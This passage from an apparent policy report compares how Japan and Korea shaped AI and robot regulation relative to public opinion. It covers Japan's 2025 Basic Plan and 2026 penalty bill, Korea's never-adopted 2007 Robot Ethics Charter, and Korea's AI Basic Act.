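Officials wrote most about public worry when they discussed how to get more people to use AI. The Japanese version of the study group's one-page overview says in a single point that many people voice anxiety about AI and that Japan lags behind other countries in developing and using it. The draft report cites a 2024 government white paper, which found that 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 56.3% in China and 46.3% in the United States. The group warned that Japan's competitiveness would suffer if this continued. It expected certification of safe systems to let citizens use AI with less worry, which would enlarge the market.

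In the Basic Plan, adopted on 23 December 2025, the Cabinet explicitly linked AI safety to public anxiety and low use of AI. It wrote that risks such as errors, discrimination, crime and cyberattacks "understandably cause public anxiety". To build momentum for "trying out AI", the Cabinet wrote, the government must "dispel public anxiety" by identifying risks quickly and ensuring transparency, fairness and safety. The plan's goal is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Its other measures to increase use include having civil servants set an example and reviewing existing regulations that get in the way.

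The wording of the Act also fits this pattern. Reviewers of the bill noticed that Articles 8 and 15 of the draft encouraged citizens to understand and take an interest in the promotion of AI research. They asked whether the real aim was for citizens to understand and take an interest in AI itself, and officials changed the text. Under the resulting law, an anxious public is expected to learn more about AI, while companies receive voluntary guidelines.

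This is the best supported of the three interpretations, but the Cabinet also traced the anxiety to real risks, and some of the remedies would make AI safer whatever people felt about it. The plan promised to roughly double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, and took Britain's institute of about 200 people as its benchmark. The Cross Marketing survey also gave officials some reason to think that safeguards would increase use, although only 22% of the reluctant respondents gave each of the leading answers.

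The approach leaves out the possibility that people might understand AI, have good safeguards and still want stricter rules. One individual told the study group that if so many people were anxious, Japan should aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI, not the one where AI is easiest to develop. The reply was again that policymakers might refer to the opinion later.

The Basic Plan discusses robots mainly as an industry. The Cabinet wants Japan to lead the world in "physical AI", meaning AI that moves robots and other machines, and proposes that the public sector create demand by buying AI robots. Ministers cited Japan's industrial data, broad industrial base and reputation for trustworthiness as advantages. They did not cite its fondness for robots, though this would have been a natural place to do so if they thought it was an advantage.

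### The governing party's 2026 white paper

The LDP developed the same idea in its *AI White Paper 2.0*, published on 19 May 2026. The party wanted to turn Japan into an "AI-driven state" by redesigning industry, government and daily life on the assumption that AI is everywhere. One of its three proposed changes in thinking about AI was to move from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". In the summary, it argued that the rise or decline of nations depends on how quickly, widely and safely they make the transition.

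A party whose voters tell pollsters they want stricter rules has an obvious reason to move the debate from regulation to trust. A government that treats lack of trust as the problem can respond with testing, certification and information, but one that treats weak regulation as the problem has to pass a stricter law. It is unclear from the polls which response people want, because someone who says that AI needs regulation may want either. But Kyodo asked specifically about stricter regulation, and a large majority said yes.

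### Penalties after all

The government began preparing binding rules about five months after the white paper. A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October 2026, and on 11 November it saw a draft that would add a safety duty, reports to the state, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, and ministers want to submit it to parliament early, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026).

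The rules would apply only to providers of highly capable AI that criminals or terrorists could use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that might cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. They would cover foreign companies if enough people in Japan used their services. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could penalize a company only for ignoring its demands for reports or its instructions to improve, not simply for having poor safety measures. The working group had not yet decided how large the penalties would be or how capable an AI system must be for the rules to cover it.

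Soft law would continue for everything else. The working group wrote that regulating the development or use of AI as such was not appropriate and that the basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change. Meanwhile, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council had begun to discuss easing regulations that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* (2026). The government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to allow wider use of AI, according to Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). At an AI summit in France in November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer international cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the closing document, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert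 mehr KI‑Sicherheit* (2026).

Public opinion is an unlikely cause of the new penalties. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's detailed account, the working group cited growing fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, the duties that California and the European Union already impose on AI companies, and some businesses' refusal to cooperate with investigations. Nothing suggests a sudden change in the public mood either. In the Ipsos polls, the share of Japanese who said that AI products made them nervous rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026, to 31%. The 2026 poll took place in the spring, so it can't show whether the autumn's events changed people's minds.

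The timing also doesn't fit a government that follows public opinion. Large majorities wanted regulation in 2022 and 2023, but the government responded with voluntary guidelines and a law without penalties. It turned to penalties in 2026, after hackers had become much more dangerous with AI and the government's own powers had failed in practice. The study group had already accepted legal restrictions in 2025 for cases where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work.

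The bill follows companies' requests more closely than the public's. The individuals who wrote to the study group wanted penalties for deepfakes and compulsory disclosure of training data, but the outline leaves both to existing laws and guidelines. The working group heard six companies on 11 November. Google asked it to avoid duties that apply before a product's release and to keep reporting narrow, while the Japanese arm of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to cover foreign providers and protect trade secrets. The outline followed a week later. It covers foreign providers, protects trade secrets and limits duties to the most capable systems. The duty to prevent cyberattacks overlaps most clearly with public demand, since 66% of GLOCOM's respondents had asked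 for stronger legal measures against the misuse of AI.

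## What became of Korea's Robot Ethics Charter?

In 2007, twelve years before Japan adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a voluntary Robot Ethics Charter, which a group of experts drafted. In 2008 parliament gave the government the legal power to adopt a charter. The government still has that power but has apparently never used it. Korean ministries have since issued several sets of ethical principles for AI.

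The charter is a good test of the popular claim that comfort with robots leads governments to choose light rules, because it was about robots and was voluntary. If the claim is true, there should be some sign of it in the charter's history.

### The 2007 announcement

The ministry said in a statement that it was preparing for the day when service robots "could become a part of daily life", according to Journal of Korean Electronics' *Korean Robots Set to Take Over the World* (2007). In March, TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) listed the subjects the ministry wanted to cover: the development of robotics, its ethical limits, the ethics of robot users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots.

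In March, BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) described a drafting team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. By May the group had grown to 12 members, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, according to Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code* (2007). Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, led the group. Neither report mentions consumer groups, trade unions or members of the public.

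The release date slipped too. In May the government planned to put the charter on the internet in early June and print it in elementary school textbooks. Later in the year the news agency AFP reported that the charter would come out by the end of 2007. The report, which Dawn published as *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer*, lists the charter's main aims as keeping humans in control of robots, preventing illegal use, protecting the data that robots collect, and making robots easy to identify and trace.

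Kim left military robots out of the charter, saying that they needed separate rules because legal liability might be a hurdle for manufacturers. The charter therefore would not have covered the sentry robot with a machine gun that Korea had unveiled the year before, which was meant for the border with North Korea.

### What the draft contained

Joo Il-yeob, a professor of security studies, set out the draft in a Korean journal article, *Development Plan of Safety Management on Intelligent Robot* (2011). It has seven short chapters:

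1. The goal is to confirm human-centred ethical norms so that humans and robots can coexist and prosper together.
2. Humans and robots must respect the dignity of each other's lives, and observe the ethics of information and engineering.
3. Humans must always judge and decide in a good way when they make and use robots.
4. A robot, as a friend, helper and partner that obeys human orders, must not injure humans.
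5. Manufacturers must make robots that protect human dignity, and must recycle robots and protect information.
6. Users must respect robots as friends of humans, and must not illegally modify or abuse them.
7. National and local governments must take effective measures to put the charter into practice.

The wording is too general to settle most practical questions. For example, an instruction to decide "in a good way" does not help an engineer work out how fast a cleaning robot may safely move near a child.

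Hwang and Park (2020), in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, compared the draft with six later Korean ethics codes, most of them about AI, and sorted the contents into 14 topics. The draft covered only five: human dignity, the use of data, human control, limits on the technology's purpose, and responsibility. It did not cover preparing for malfunctions or monitoring products after sale, although a malfunctioning household robot could clearly hurt its owner.

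The draft charter was never a response to the threat of lethal AI weapons, because Kim had already excluded military robots. Hwang and Park nevertheless counted its ban on injuring humans as part of the response to that threat by seven codes, which they thought responded fairly well together. They also found it ironic that Korea was developing an armed robot for the border at the same time.

### The debt to Asimov

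Reporters expected the charter to follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov invented for short stories in the early 1940s. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

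The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described the charter as "likely to be modeled" on these laws, and Reuters made a similar prediction in May. Neither report attributed the prediction to an official, and the final text did not yet exist.

The draft charter borrowed less from Asimov than expected. Chapter 4 contains his ban on injuring humans and the idea that robots obey. It leaves out the duty to rescue people and the ranking of the laws, under which Asimov's robots must refuse an order to hurt someone. The draft also doesn't require robots to protect themselves. Instead, chapter 6 makes users responsible for not abusing them, a duty that Asimov's laws don't include.

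A robot can follow Asimov's laws only if it understands what counts as harm, and no robot on sale in 2007 did. Korea's standards agency later worked out what the laws could mean for real products, as Joo describes. It matched the first law to avoiding collisions, keeping to safe speeds and removing sharp edges. It matched the second to easy-to-use controls and emergency stops that override everything else, and the third to security against unauthorised users and a body that survives knocks and falls. The company that designs the robot is responsible for all of these.

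### A law for robots?

The charter was not a law, and most of it was about people, but foreign reports often gave the impression that Korea was legislating for machines. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), a note in the trade journal *Industrial Robot*, announced new rules "not for its citizens but for the robot population". Of the charter's six chapters that contain duties, only chapter 4 is addressed to robots alone. Chapter 2 covers humans and robots together, and the others cover humans in general, manufacturers, users and governments. Kim told AFP that robot ethics were "part of human ethics".

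Officials and drafters were partly to blame for the misunderstanding, though. Shim Hak-bong, who ran the ministry's robot team, told Reuters that the code was for robots as well as their users and makers. The draft states that robots should not injure people and that humans and robots should respect the dignity of each other's lives, as if robots were alive. A reader who took this literally could reasonably conclude that Korea expected robots to have duties.

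### The charter in the Intelligent Robots Act

The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defines the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make or use intelligent robots, not for the robots themselves. It defines intelligent robots as mechanical devices that sense their surroundings, judge the situation and move by themselves. The charter is meant to prevent harms "such as destruction of social order" as robots become more capable, and to make sure that robots improve people's lives.

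The rest of the Act mainly aims to build a robot industry, through five-year plans, financial support, special companies that invest in robot businesses, and areas called "robotlands" with exhibition halls and other robot facilities.

Under Article 18, the government "may" enact and promulgate a charter, and must take measures to spread it. Ministries can ask each other for data and help, and a presidential decree sets the procedure. Because of the word "may", the government breaks no law if it never adopts a charter. Article 5 still requires every five-year plan to cover how the charter is put into practice.

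The version of the decree that Joo quotes, in force from December 2010, requires the charter to cover the ethical direction of robot technology, and the values and rules of conduct for developing, making and using robots. Before adopting the charter, the minister must consult other ministries and organisations involved with robots. The provisions Joo quotes do not mention consulting the public. The current decree, which the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) administers, still has an article on the charter's content, and another on the membership of a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee.

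Even if adopted, the charter described in the Korean Act would have been soft law, unlike the Charter of the United Nations, because Article 18 gives companies and users no duties and sets no penalties. Joo complained that the charter was the only part of the Act and its decrees that really dealt with regulating robot safety, and that it might lack force.

### Why the government never adopted it

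In 2008 the ministry, by then the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, held Korea's first workshop on robot ethics in Seoul. According to Joo, participants agreed that the robot industry needed ethics research to keep growing, and that the government should balance technology and ethics. But they decided that experts and society first had to settle several questions. Is a robot just a machine that people make and use, or a new species? How would the charter relate to other human norms? How could it reflect the views of different religions, cultures and social classes? How far should people treat a robot as human, or as capable of morality? The ministry postponed the charter to the medium or long term.

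The government could have adopted a useful code without waiting for agreement on whether robots are a new species, which is a long way off. Rules on recycling robots or protecting the data they collect do not depend on what a robot is, and parliament had defined the charter as a code for people. The difficult questions came from the parts of the draft that gave robots duties and dignity.

The charter was still a draft in 2011, when Joo called for the government to adopt it quickly. Joo also thought the draft paid too little attention to robots' point of view. Joo wanted Korea to consider giving future robots rights to life and property and punishing them for crimes, which would have made agreement even harder.

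In 2018 the researcher Young Lim Choi and four colleagues drew up a revised charter, which they presented at a robot ethics conference in London the following year. There is no sign that the government adopted their proposal. In 2020 Hwang and Park still listed the 2007 text as a draft.

Parliament had amended the Act 21 times by October 2025, but the version from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) still has Article 18 on enacting a charter. Some amendments only updated a ministry's name, but Parliament also deleted the whole chapter on robot investment companies. It added binding rules to the same Act when a product needed them. In 2023 it created safety certification for outdoor mobile robots, such as delivery robots, and the change took effect that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment bill for the Intelligent Robot Development and Distribution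 Promotion Act*.

The five-year plans have also shifted to other priorities. The government settled the fourth plan in January 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Hwawoo (2024), its four main tasks were to make the robot industry more competitive, spread Korean robots throughout the market, create a favourable environment for advanced robots, and coordinate support from ministries and business. None was about ethics, although the full plan may mention the charter.

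The delay probably lasted so long because nobody in government needed the charter. The ministry could subsidise, plan and promote the industry without it. Jang (2018), of the Korea Legislation Research Institute, wrote that Korean law on AI concentrated on developing and spreading the technology, and that Korea had not yet begun a serious debate about its social and economic effects.

By then official interest had also shifted from robots to AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT had issued guidelines for an "intelligence information society" in 2018, and in December 2020 it published ethical standards for AI. According to Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*, these had three principles (human dignity, the public good, and using technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements. The transport ministry had separate guidelines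 for self-driving cars.

On 14 August 2026 the science ministry presented a draft of national AI ethics principles at a seminar in Seoul, with three core values and seven guiding principles, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026). The final text, the *Republic of Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), is dated a week later. Its preface refers to the AI Basic Act, Korea's binding AI law, and discusses overreliance on AI, fair payment for creative work used in training, changes to jobs, and disinformation. These concerns are very different from those of 2007, when the charter's drafters were thinking about machines in people's homes.

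The 2026 principles do not formally replace the charter, since Article 18 is still in force. But a ministry that wanted a voluntary code for AI-controlled robots could now refer companies to the principles, so there is even less reason to finish the charter.

### Who wanted a charter?

There is little evidence that public opinion led to the draft. Neither the ministry's statements in 2007 nor Joo's article mentions a survey or public consultation before the draft. Shim told Reuters that the government would "seek for national consensus", but the drafters were already at work. The 2008 workshop found that this consensus did not exist.

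Kim's comments suggest that the drafters wanted to change public opinion. Kim said that to make the transition to a robot society, "we have to change our system and national mind". The plan to print the charter in textbooks fits this aim, because young children would learn that robots were friends. In the thermostat model, this means the government was trying to change W, the policy the public wants, rather than respond to it.

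Commentators disagreed about how Koreans felt about robots. McGee, in *A Robot Code of Ethics*, wrote that South Koreans "really love robots", then turned to government subsidies for the industry. Four years later, Joo wrote that pessimistic media reports were making the public more anxious about robots. Joo's examples of danger were largely military drones and films such as *Terminator Salvation*, but they also included industrial robot accidents, which killed 11 people in Korea between 2002 and 2009, nine of them in manufacturing. Neither writer cited a survey of public attitudes. The best evidence that Koreans are comfortable with social robots is Lee and Šabanović's study, which appeared in 2014, too late to explain the 2007 draft.

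Industrial promotion explains much more. The ministry that announced the charter was responsible for industry and was spending heavily on robots. Reuters reported about $80 million a year for research and development, while AFP reported $108 million for the industry. Officials hoped for a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. Shim told AFP that the charter reflected "our determination to secure the upper hand in the field of service robots", which is unusually direct evidence of motive because Shim was the official in charge. At the time, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr argued in *minding the machines* that the Korean agenda had little to do with machine intelligence or robot ethics.

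The drafters could have had an industrial motive and still cared about safety. A company that wants to sell robots to families has good reason to want families to trust the robots, and Kim's aim of keeping humans in control would have served both sales and safety.

National image probably mattered as well. The government believed its charter would be the first in the world, and Shim presented the plan at an international robotics conference in 2007. Joo later argued that Korea should use the foreign attention its draft had received to lead the writing of an international charter. BioEdge's *South Korea to be leader in robot ethics* noted that the country was still recovering from the scandal over Hwang Woo-suk, the scientist who faked cloning data. A robot charter might have helped Korea look responsible again, but the connection is BioEdge's, and there is no evidence that the ministry had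 the scandal in mind.

Experts supplied many of the ideas. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio proposed a discussion of "roboethics" in 2002, and researchers held the first international symposium on it in Sanremo in 2004. That same year, a robot conference in Fukuoka, Japan, issued a World Robot Declaration, which predicted that robots would be "partners that coexist with human beings". The Korean draft uses very similar language about coexistence and partnership, so it is hard to treat it as an expression of a specifically Korean feeling about robots.

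### Objections at the time

Two students at Sogang University in Seoul gave Reuters opposite reactions to the charter. Cheon Joon-suck feared that ethical rules would restrict research before anyone had built advanced robots. Kim Jae-jin thought a charter could counter the gloomy future that people saw in science fiction films and show them that science was safe. Both judged the charter by how it would affect the development or acceptance of robots, though two students cannot represent public opinion.

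Kim Dae-won answered the first worry by telling AFP that the charter was not meant to restrict the development of robotics. The text supports this, since it bans little beyond illegal modification and abuse by users and gives no authority the power to stop a research project.

The robot industry mainly complained that the charter would be too vague. Min Young-gi, a manager at the Korea Advanced Intelligent Robot Association, which manufacturers had set up, did not oppose a charter but said the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". The association's members were preparing to put robots in nurseries and needed to know what made a robot safe.

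The ministry did more to meet this demand than to finish the charter. It had already developed two general safety standards for service robots in 2006, and it announced five more in January 2008. They covered electrical safety, charging, resistance to loads and falls, and the shape of the robot's body, including sharp edges and gaps that could trap a small child's fingers.

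## Why did Korea, whose public is enthusiastic about AI, pass a binding AI law?

Korea's government never adopted the Robot Ethics Charter, but in December 2024 the National Assembly passed a binding law on AI. Japan chose voluntary guidelines. From the popular claim, one would expect the opposite, because Koreans are much more excited about AI than the Japanese, and the two publics want regulation about equally.

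The most likely explanation is that Korean lawmakers wanted a law to build up the AI industry and added safety duties partly because they expected trustworthy AI to spread faster. The law's text shows little influence from public opinion. The duties are binding, but the fines are small, and the government has put off most enforcement until at least January 2027.

### What the Act requires

The Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, or AI Basic Act, became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official list (2026) has 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. Judging by the numbering, parliament added three of these articles later, all on promoting AI.

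The safety rules apply to three kinds of AI, which can overlap.

| Kind of AI | What it covers | Main duties of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | AI that imitates its input data to produce text, pictures and other output | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label the output |
| High-impact AI | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas | Tell users in advance, manage risks, explain results, protect users, put people in charge of oversight and keep records |
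| High-performance AI | The largest models, defined partly by at least 10²⁶ operations of computing in training | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and respond to safety accidents |

CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten high-impact areas, including drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, transport, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add more by decree. Robots are not a separate entry, though a surgical robot that uses AI could count as a medical device.

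A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, would probably have to plan for the software's risks, be ready to explain the software's results and assign people to oversee it. It would also have to publish the main points on its website and keep its records for five years, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide. But it would only have to "endeavour" to assess the software's impact on applicants' basic rights beforehand. The company could still sell the software, since the Act lets companies deploy the systems it covers as long as they meet the duties, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

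Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they have total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The ministry's plans covered OpenAI and Google, according to the headline of Asia Business Daily's September 2025 article *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The Act also provides a legal basis for an AI Safety Institute.

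The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a foreign company with just enough revenue to need a representative, that is 0.003% of annual revenue. The minister's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation matters more. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, explains that the minister could order a company to withdraw high-impact AI until it has the required safeguards.

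### Nineteen bills and two parties

The Act merged 19 bills introduced after the new National Assembly began in May 2024. Five came from the governing party, 12 came from the opposition and two were sponsored jointly (law firm Shin & Kim, 2024, *AI Basic Act Passes the National Assembly*). Support continued through a constitutional crisis. The Judiciary Committee approved the merged bill on 17 December, three days after the Assembly impeached President Yoon, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December.

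Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports disputes in the committee over the law's scope, copyright in training data, and a late addition that let the science ministry investigate companies. The ministry answered that parliament could settle the open questions in later laws. Members evidently preferred an incomplete law to none.

Korean legislators had been trying to pass an AI law since 2021, when members of the previous National Assembly began introducing bills. The title of one 2022 bill paired fostering the AI industry with securing trustworthiness. These efforts began before both ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act, so neither can be the original reason Korean politicians wanted a law.

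The EU supplied a model for Korea's rules. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a study of a medical AI tool, treats Korea's high-impact category as equivalent to the EU's high-risk one. Korean commentators also emphasized that Korea was second in the world after the EU, and Edaily's *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026) repeats the claim. But Japanese officials watched the same EU law and decided against copying it, so the EU's example can explain the form of Korea's rules better than the decision to adopt them.

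Korea also had its own model in the Intelligent Robots Act of 2008, which attached rules of conduct to a law for promoting an industry. The AI Basic Act does the same but adds duties with penalties. Yang (2025), in a journal of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a government research institute, describes the AI Basic Act as a mixture of the European emphasis on basic rights and the American emphasis on industry, with more weight on industry. Kim and Omaar (2025), in a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, call it the first law in the world to combine AI strategy, promotion and regulation.

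### What companies and campaigners wanted

This combination helps explain why Korean companies did not simply oppose the law. Jeon (2025), in a report for the Center for Free Enterprise, a pro-market think tank in Seoul, writes that companies welcomed the reduced legal uncertainty and expected more government support. They worried most that the definition of high-impact AI was vague enough to cover far more systems than lawmakers intended. Kim and Omaar praised the promotion measures but objected to the rules, especially the computing threshold and the labelling duty, which they thought would add paperwork without making companies more accountable.

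Campaigners wanted more protection. In 2021, 120 civic groups issued a joint declaration demanding an AI policy that guaranteed human rights, safety and democracy. In 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, objected to an earlier bill's principle of allowing AI first and regulating it afterwards. The Act partly addresses these concerns by imposing duties for AI in policing, hiring and public services, but it leaves assessing effects on rights close to voluntary.

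The deepfake scandal of 2024 seems an obvious cause, because it broke while the bills were pending. In August, Korean media exposed Telegram chat groups whose members shared fake sexual images of schoolgirls, teachers and other women they knew. Parliament responded through criminal law, and in September it made possessing or watching such images a crime.

The AI Basic Act does little about that problem. Its labelling duty applies to businesses that provide AI, not to a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate. Officials had also worried about deepfakes for years. The Korean government's *Strategy to Realise Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists a fake video of Barack Obama among the incidents that showed a need for action. The scandal may have made legislators more willing to vote for labels, but the bills had other origins.

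### A law on hold

Enforcement has been very light. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it defers fines and investigations except in exceptional cases. The minister can order a company to correct a violation only after an investigation, so the grace period suspends most of that power too. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

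The same article says the government changed the name of the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. By then Lee Jae-myung had become president. Members of his party had sponsored many of the bills while in opposition, but the change of government did not produce a stricter law. In September 2025 the ministry presented a draft decree built on "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The public could comment on the decree from 12 November to 22 December, ending a month before the law took effect.

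Companies have mostly spent 2026 trying to find out what the Act means. By September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about disclosure and labelling and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact, according to the Electronic Times' *Gaps in Interpretation Across the AI Basic Act* (2026). One confusing rule lets a company use an invisible watermark that only machines can read, but requires it to also tell people at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complained that this defeated the purpose of an invisible mark.

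In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked the ministry for 19 changes, according to Busan Ilbo's *Regulating Even In-House AI?* (2026). It wanted lighter treatment for AI that companies use only internally, and a narrower definition of generative AI, because the present one might cover software that only calculates a score. It also wanted developers of high-impact AI to give information about safety measures to the companies that use their systems, in place of public disclosure. And it asked the ministry to speed up two sets of detailed rules, on high-impact and high-performance AI. The ministry had published drafts in March and July but adopted neither.

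Parliament has amended the Act mainly to promote AI. Under changes in force since July 2026, public bodies must give priority to AI products when buying, and the state must help people who have difficulty using AI. An October amendment requires training data built with public money to be shared, according to Newspim's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes* (2026).

Some members also want to tighten the rules. *About Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act* (An, 2026) counted nine new bills between late June and early August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. Other bills would ease the labelling duty, for instance for simple colour correction. In November, the strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with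 separate legislation for defence, according to ZDNet Korea's *Existing Laws First in AI Legislation* (2026).

The Act still counts as binding in a comparison of the four countries because its duties are law and the ministry can end the grace period without returning to parliament. In practice, though, Korean companies in 2026 have faced little more immediate pressure than Japanese companies following voluntary guidelines.

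### Did polls influence the Act?

The ministry surveyed 765 people online about AI in June and July 2024, while the bills were pending. About six in ten said AI brought more benefits than risks, according to *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*. The most common worries were malfunctions (18.5%) and malicious use (18.3%). An official commentary on the Digital Bill of Rights (2024), a government statement of principles, also includes results from a 2023 opinion survey, but states that it does not settle any ministry's policy. There is no evidence that either poll changed the bills, and a finding that most people see more benefits than risks gives little support for penalties.

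The most detailed Korean poll on the Act's own rules came a year after parliament passed it. *Perceptions of AI-Generated Images and Videos* (Hankook Research, 2026) surveyed 1,000 adults online in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect. Only 4% knew the Act in detail, 24% knew something about it, 43% had heard only the name, and 30% had never heard of it. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, and the lack of attention may have made it easier for parties that agreed on little else to pass a technical law. Quiet politics produced soft law in Japan, so Korea's binding Act shows that a lack of public attention does not always lead to voluntary rules.

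Koreans liked the labelling rule once they heard about it. In the same poll, 77% expected it to reduce the spread of fake images, and 68% thought users would notice the labels easily. But when Hankook Research showed people a video with a line of text saying that generative AI had made it, only 39% noticed the text. Among people under 30, 82% noticed it, compared with 16% of those aged 70 or over, so the rule may not protect older people, who most need it.

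Hankook Research has also asked whether Korea is prepared for the problems AI may cause. In its *2025 Survey on Perceptions of AI* (2025), 50% said the country was badly prepared, down from 60% in mid-2024 and 57% in 2023. The fall fits Soroka and Wlezien's model, since parliament passed the Act between the last two surveys. But so few people know about the law that it can't explain much of the change. The share who said Korea was well prepared rose only from 20% to 23%, and most of the remaining shift was to "don't know".

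### Excited about AI, gloomy about jobs

Ipsos found that 74% of Koreans are excited about AI products, but only 14% expect AI to improve the job market. Hankook Research's June 2025 poll suggests how people hold both views. Respondents could report several feelings at once, and 79% felt anticipation about AI while 60% felt fear. People interested in AI felt more of both than people who were not.

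Koreans also seem to distinguish between the country's gains and their own. In that poll, 81% agreed that AI would be a new engine of growth for the economy, and 70% said AI was already good for society, but only 52% said it was good for their own lives. 68% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. People who expect the economy to grow but the gains to go to others have good reason to be excited by the products and worried about work.

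The Act fits Koreans' hopes for AI much better than their fears. Its purpose clause includes "strengthening national competitiveness", and its longest chapter is about promoting AI. The national plan that the Act requires, *Korea's AI Action Plan* (2026), presents AI as the way to return the economy to growth and aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It is hard to say whether voters' hopes caused any of this, because governments also promote industries that voters have never thought about, as Korea did with robots in 2008.

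Worries about work are much less visible in the law. Hiring decisions count as high-impact, which protects an applicant from an unfair algorithm but not a worker whose job disappears. None of the article headings refers to job losses. Parliament later came closer to the subject with the July 2026 changes, which concern groups with poor access to AI. Shin & Kim (2026) report that the draft decree added job seekers, women with career breaks, and farmers and fishers to these groups. But that measure helps people use AI, on the assumption that access is their problem. A bill from the small Progressive Party would go further and treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, but it was still in committee in August.

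### What "trust" means in the title

The law's Korean title refers to creating a foundation for trust, which could mean responding to people who distrust AI or getting more people to use it. The clearest evidence of what officials meant is the government's 2021 strategy, which defines trustworthiness as a core value for putting AI ethics into practice and for raising users' acceptance of AI. The strategy's stated goal was to make Korea an AI power by maximising AI's benefits while minimising its risks and side effects.

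Officials did cite real incidents when they wrote it, including the Obama video and Iruda, a Korean chatbot whose maker withdrew it in January 2021 after it made hateful remarks about minorities. They responded to public concern, but treated it largely as something that could slow the spread of AI. The Act's purpose clause likewise links trust with the "sound development" of AI, though it puts human rights and dignity first.

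Koreans' willingness to trust AI was close to the international average in Gillespie and colleagues' survey. If parliament had been responding to a crisis of public trust, it might have let the ministry impose larger fines, and the government might have started imposing them sooner. The labelling rule seems the most likely direct response to distrust, because it gives people information they want. It also supports adoption, since 71% of respondents told Hankook Research that they could trust AI-made content if it carried a label.

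"Trust" in the title is therefore mostly about using protection to speed up adoption. In November 2026 the strategy committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, still described the aim both ways, promising consistent AI laws so that companies could plan and citizens could feel at ease, according to the Electronic Times (2026). Japan's Cabinet reasoned much the same way under a law without penalties, so reasoning about trust can't explain why Korea's rules are binding. That is better explained by the long effort by members of both parties to pass a law, and by the European model available to them when they succeeded.

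## Why do Singapore and China, whose publics are both positive about AI, regulate it so differently?

Korea and Japan differ in both public attitudes toward AI and how they regulate it, so it is hard to tell whether one causes the other. Singapore and China are easier to compare because most people in both countries are excited about AI products, and around two-thirds want AI regulated. Yet Singapore mostly publishes voluntary guidance, while China requires companies to register many AI services and penalises those that break its rules.

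Public opinion probably didn't cause either country's approach. Singapore's officials say they want people to trust AI and companies to have room to innovate. China's officials want the industry to grow too, but they also want to control what people see online, and most of their AI rules reflect that aim. Public opinion seems to have mattered mainly for specific rules, such as China's protections for delivery riders.

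### Singapore's guidance for companies

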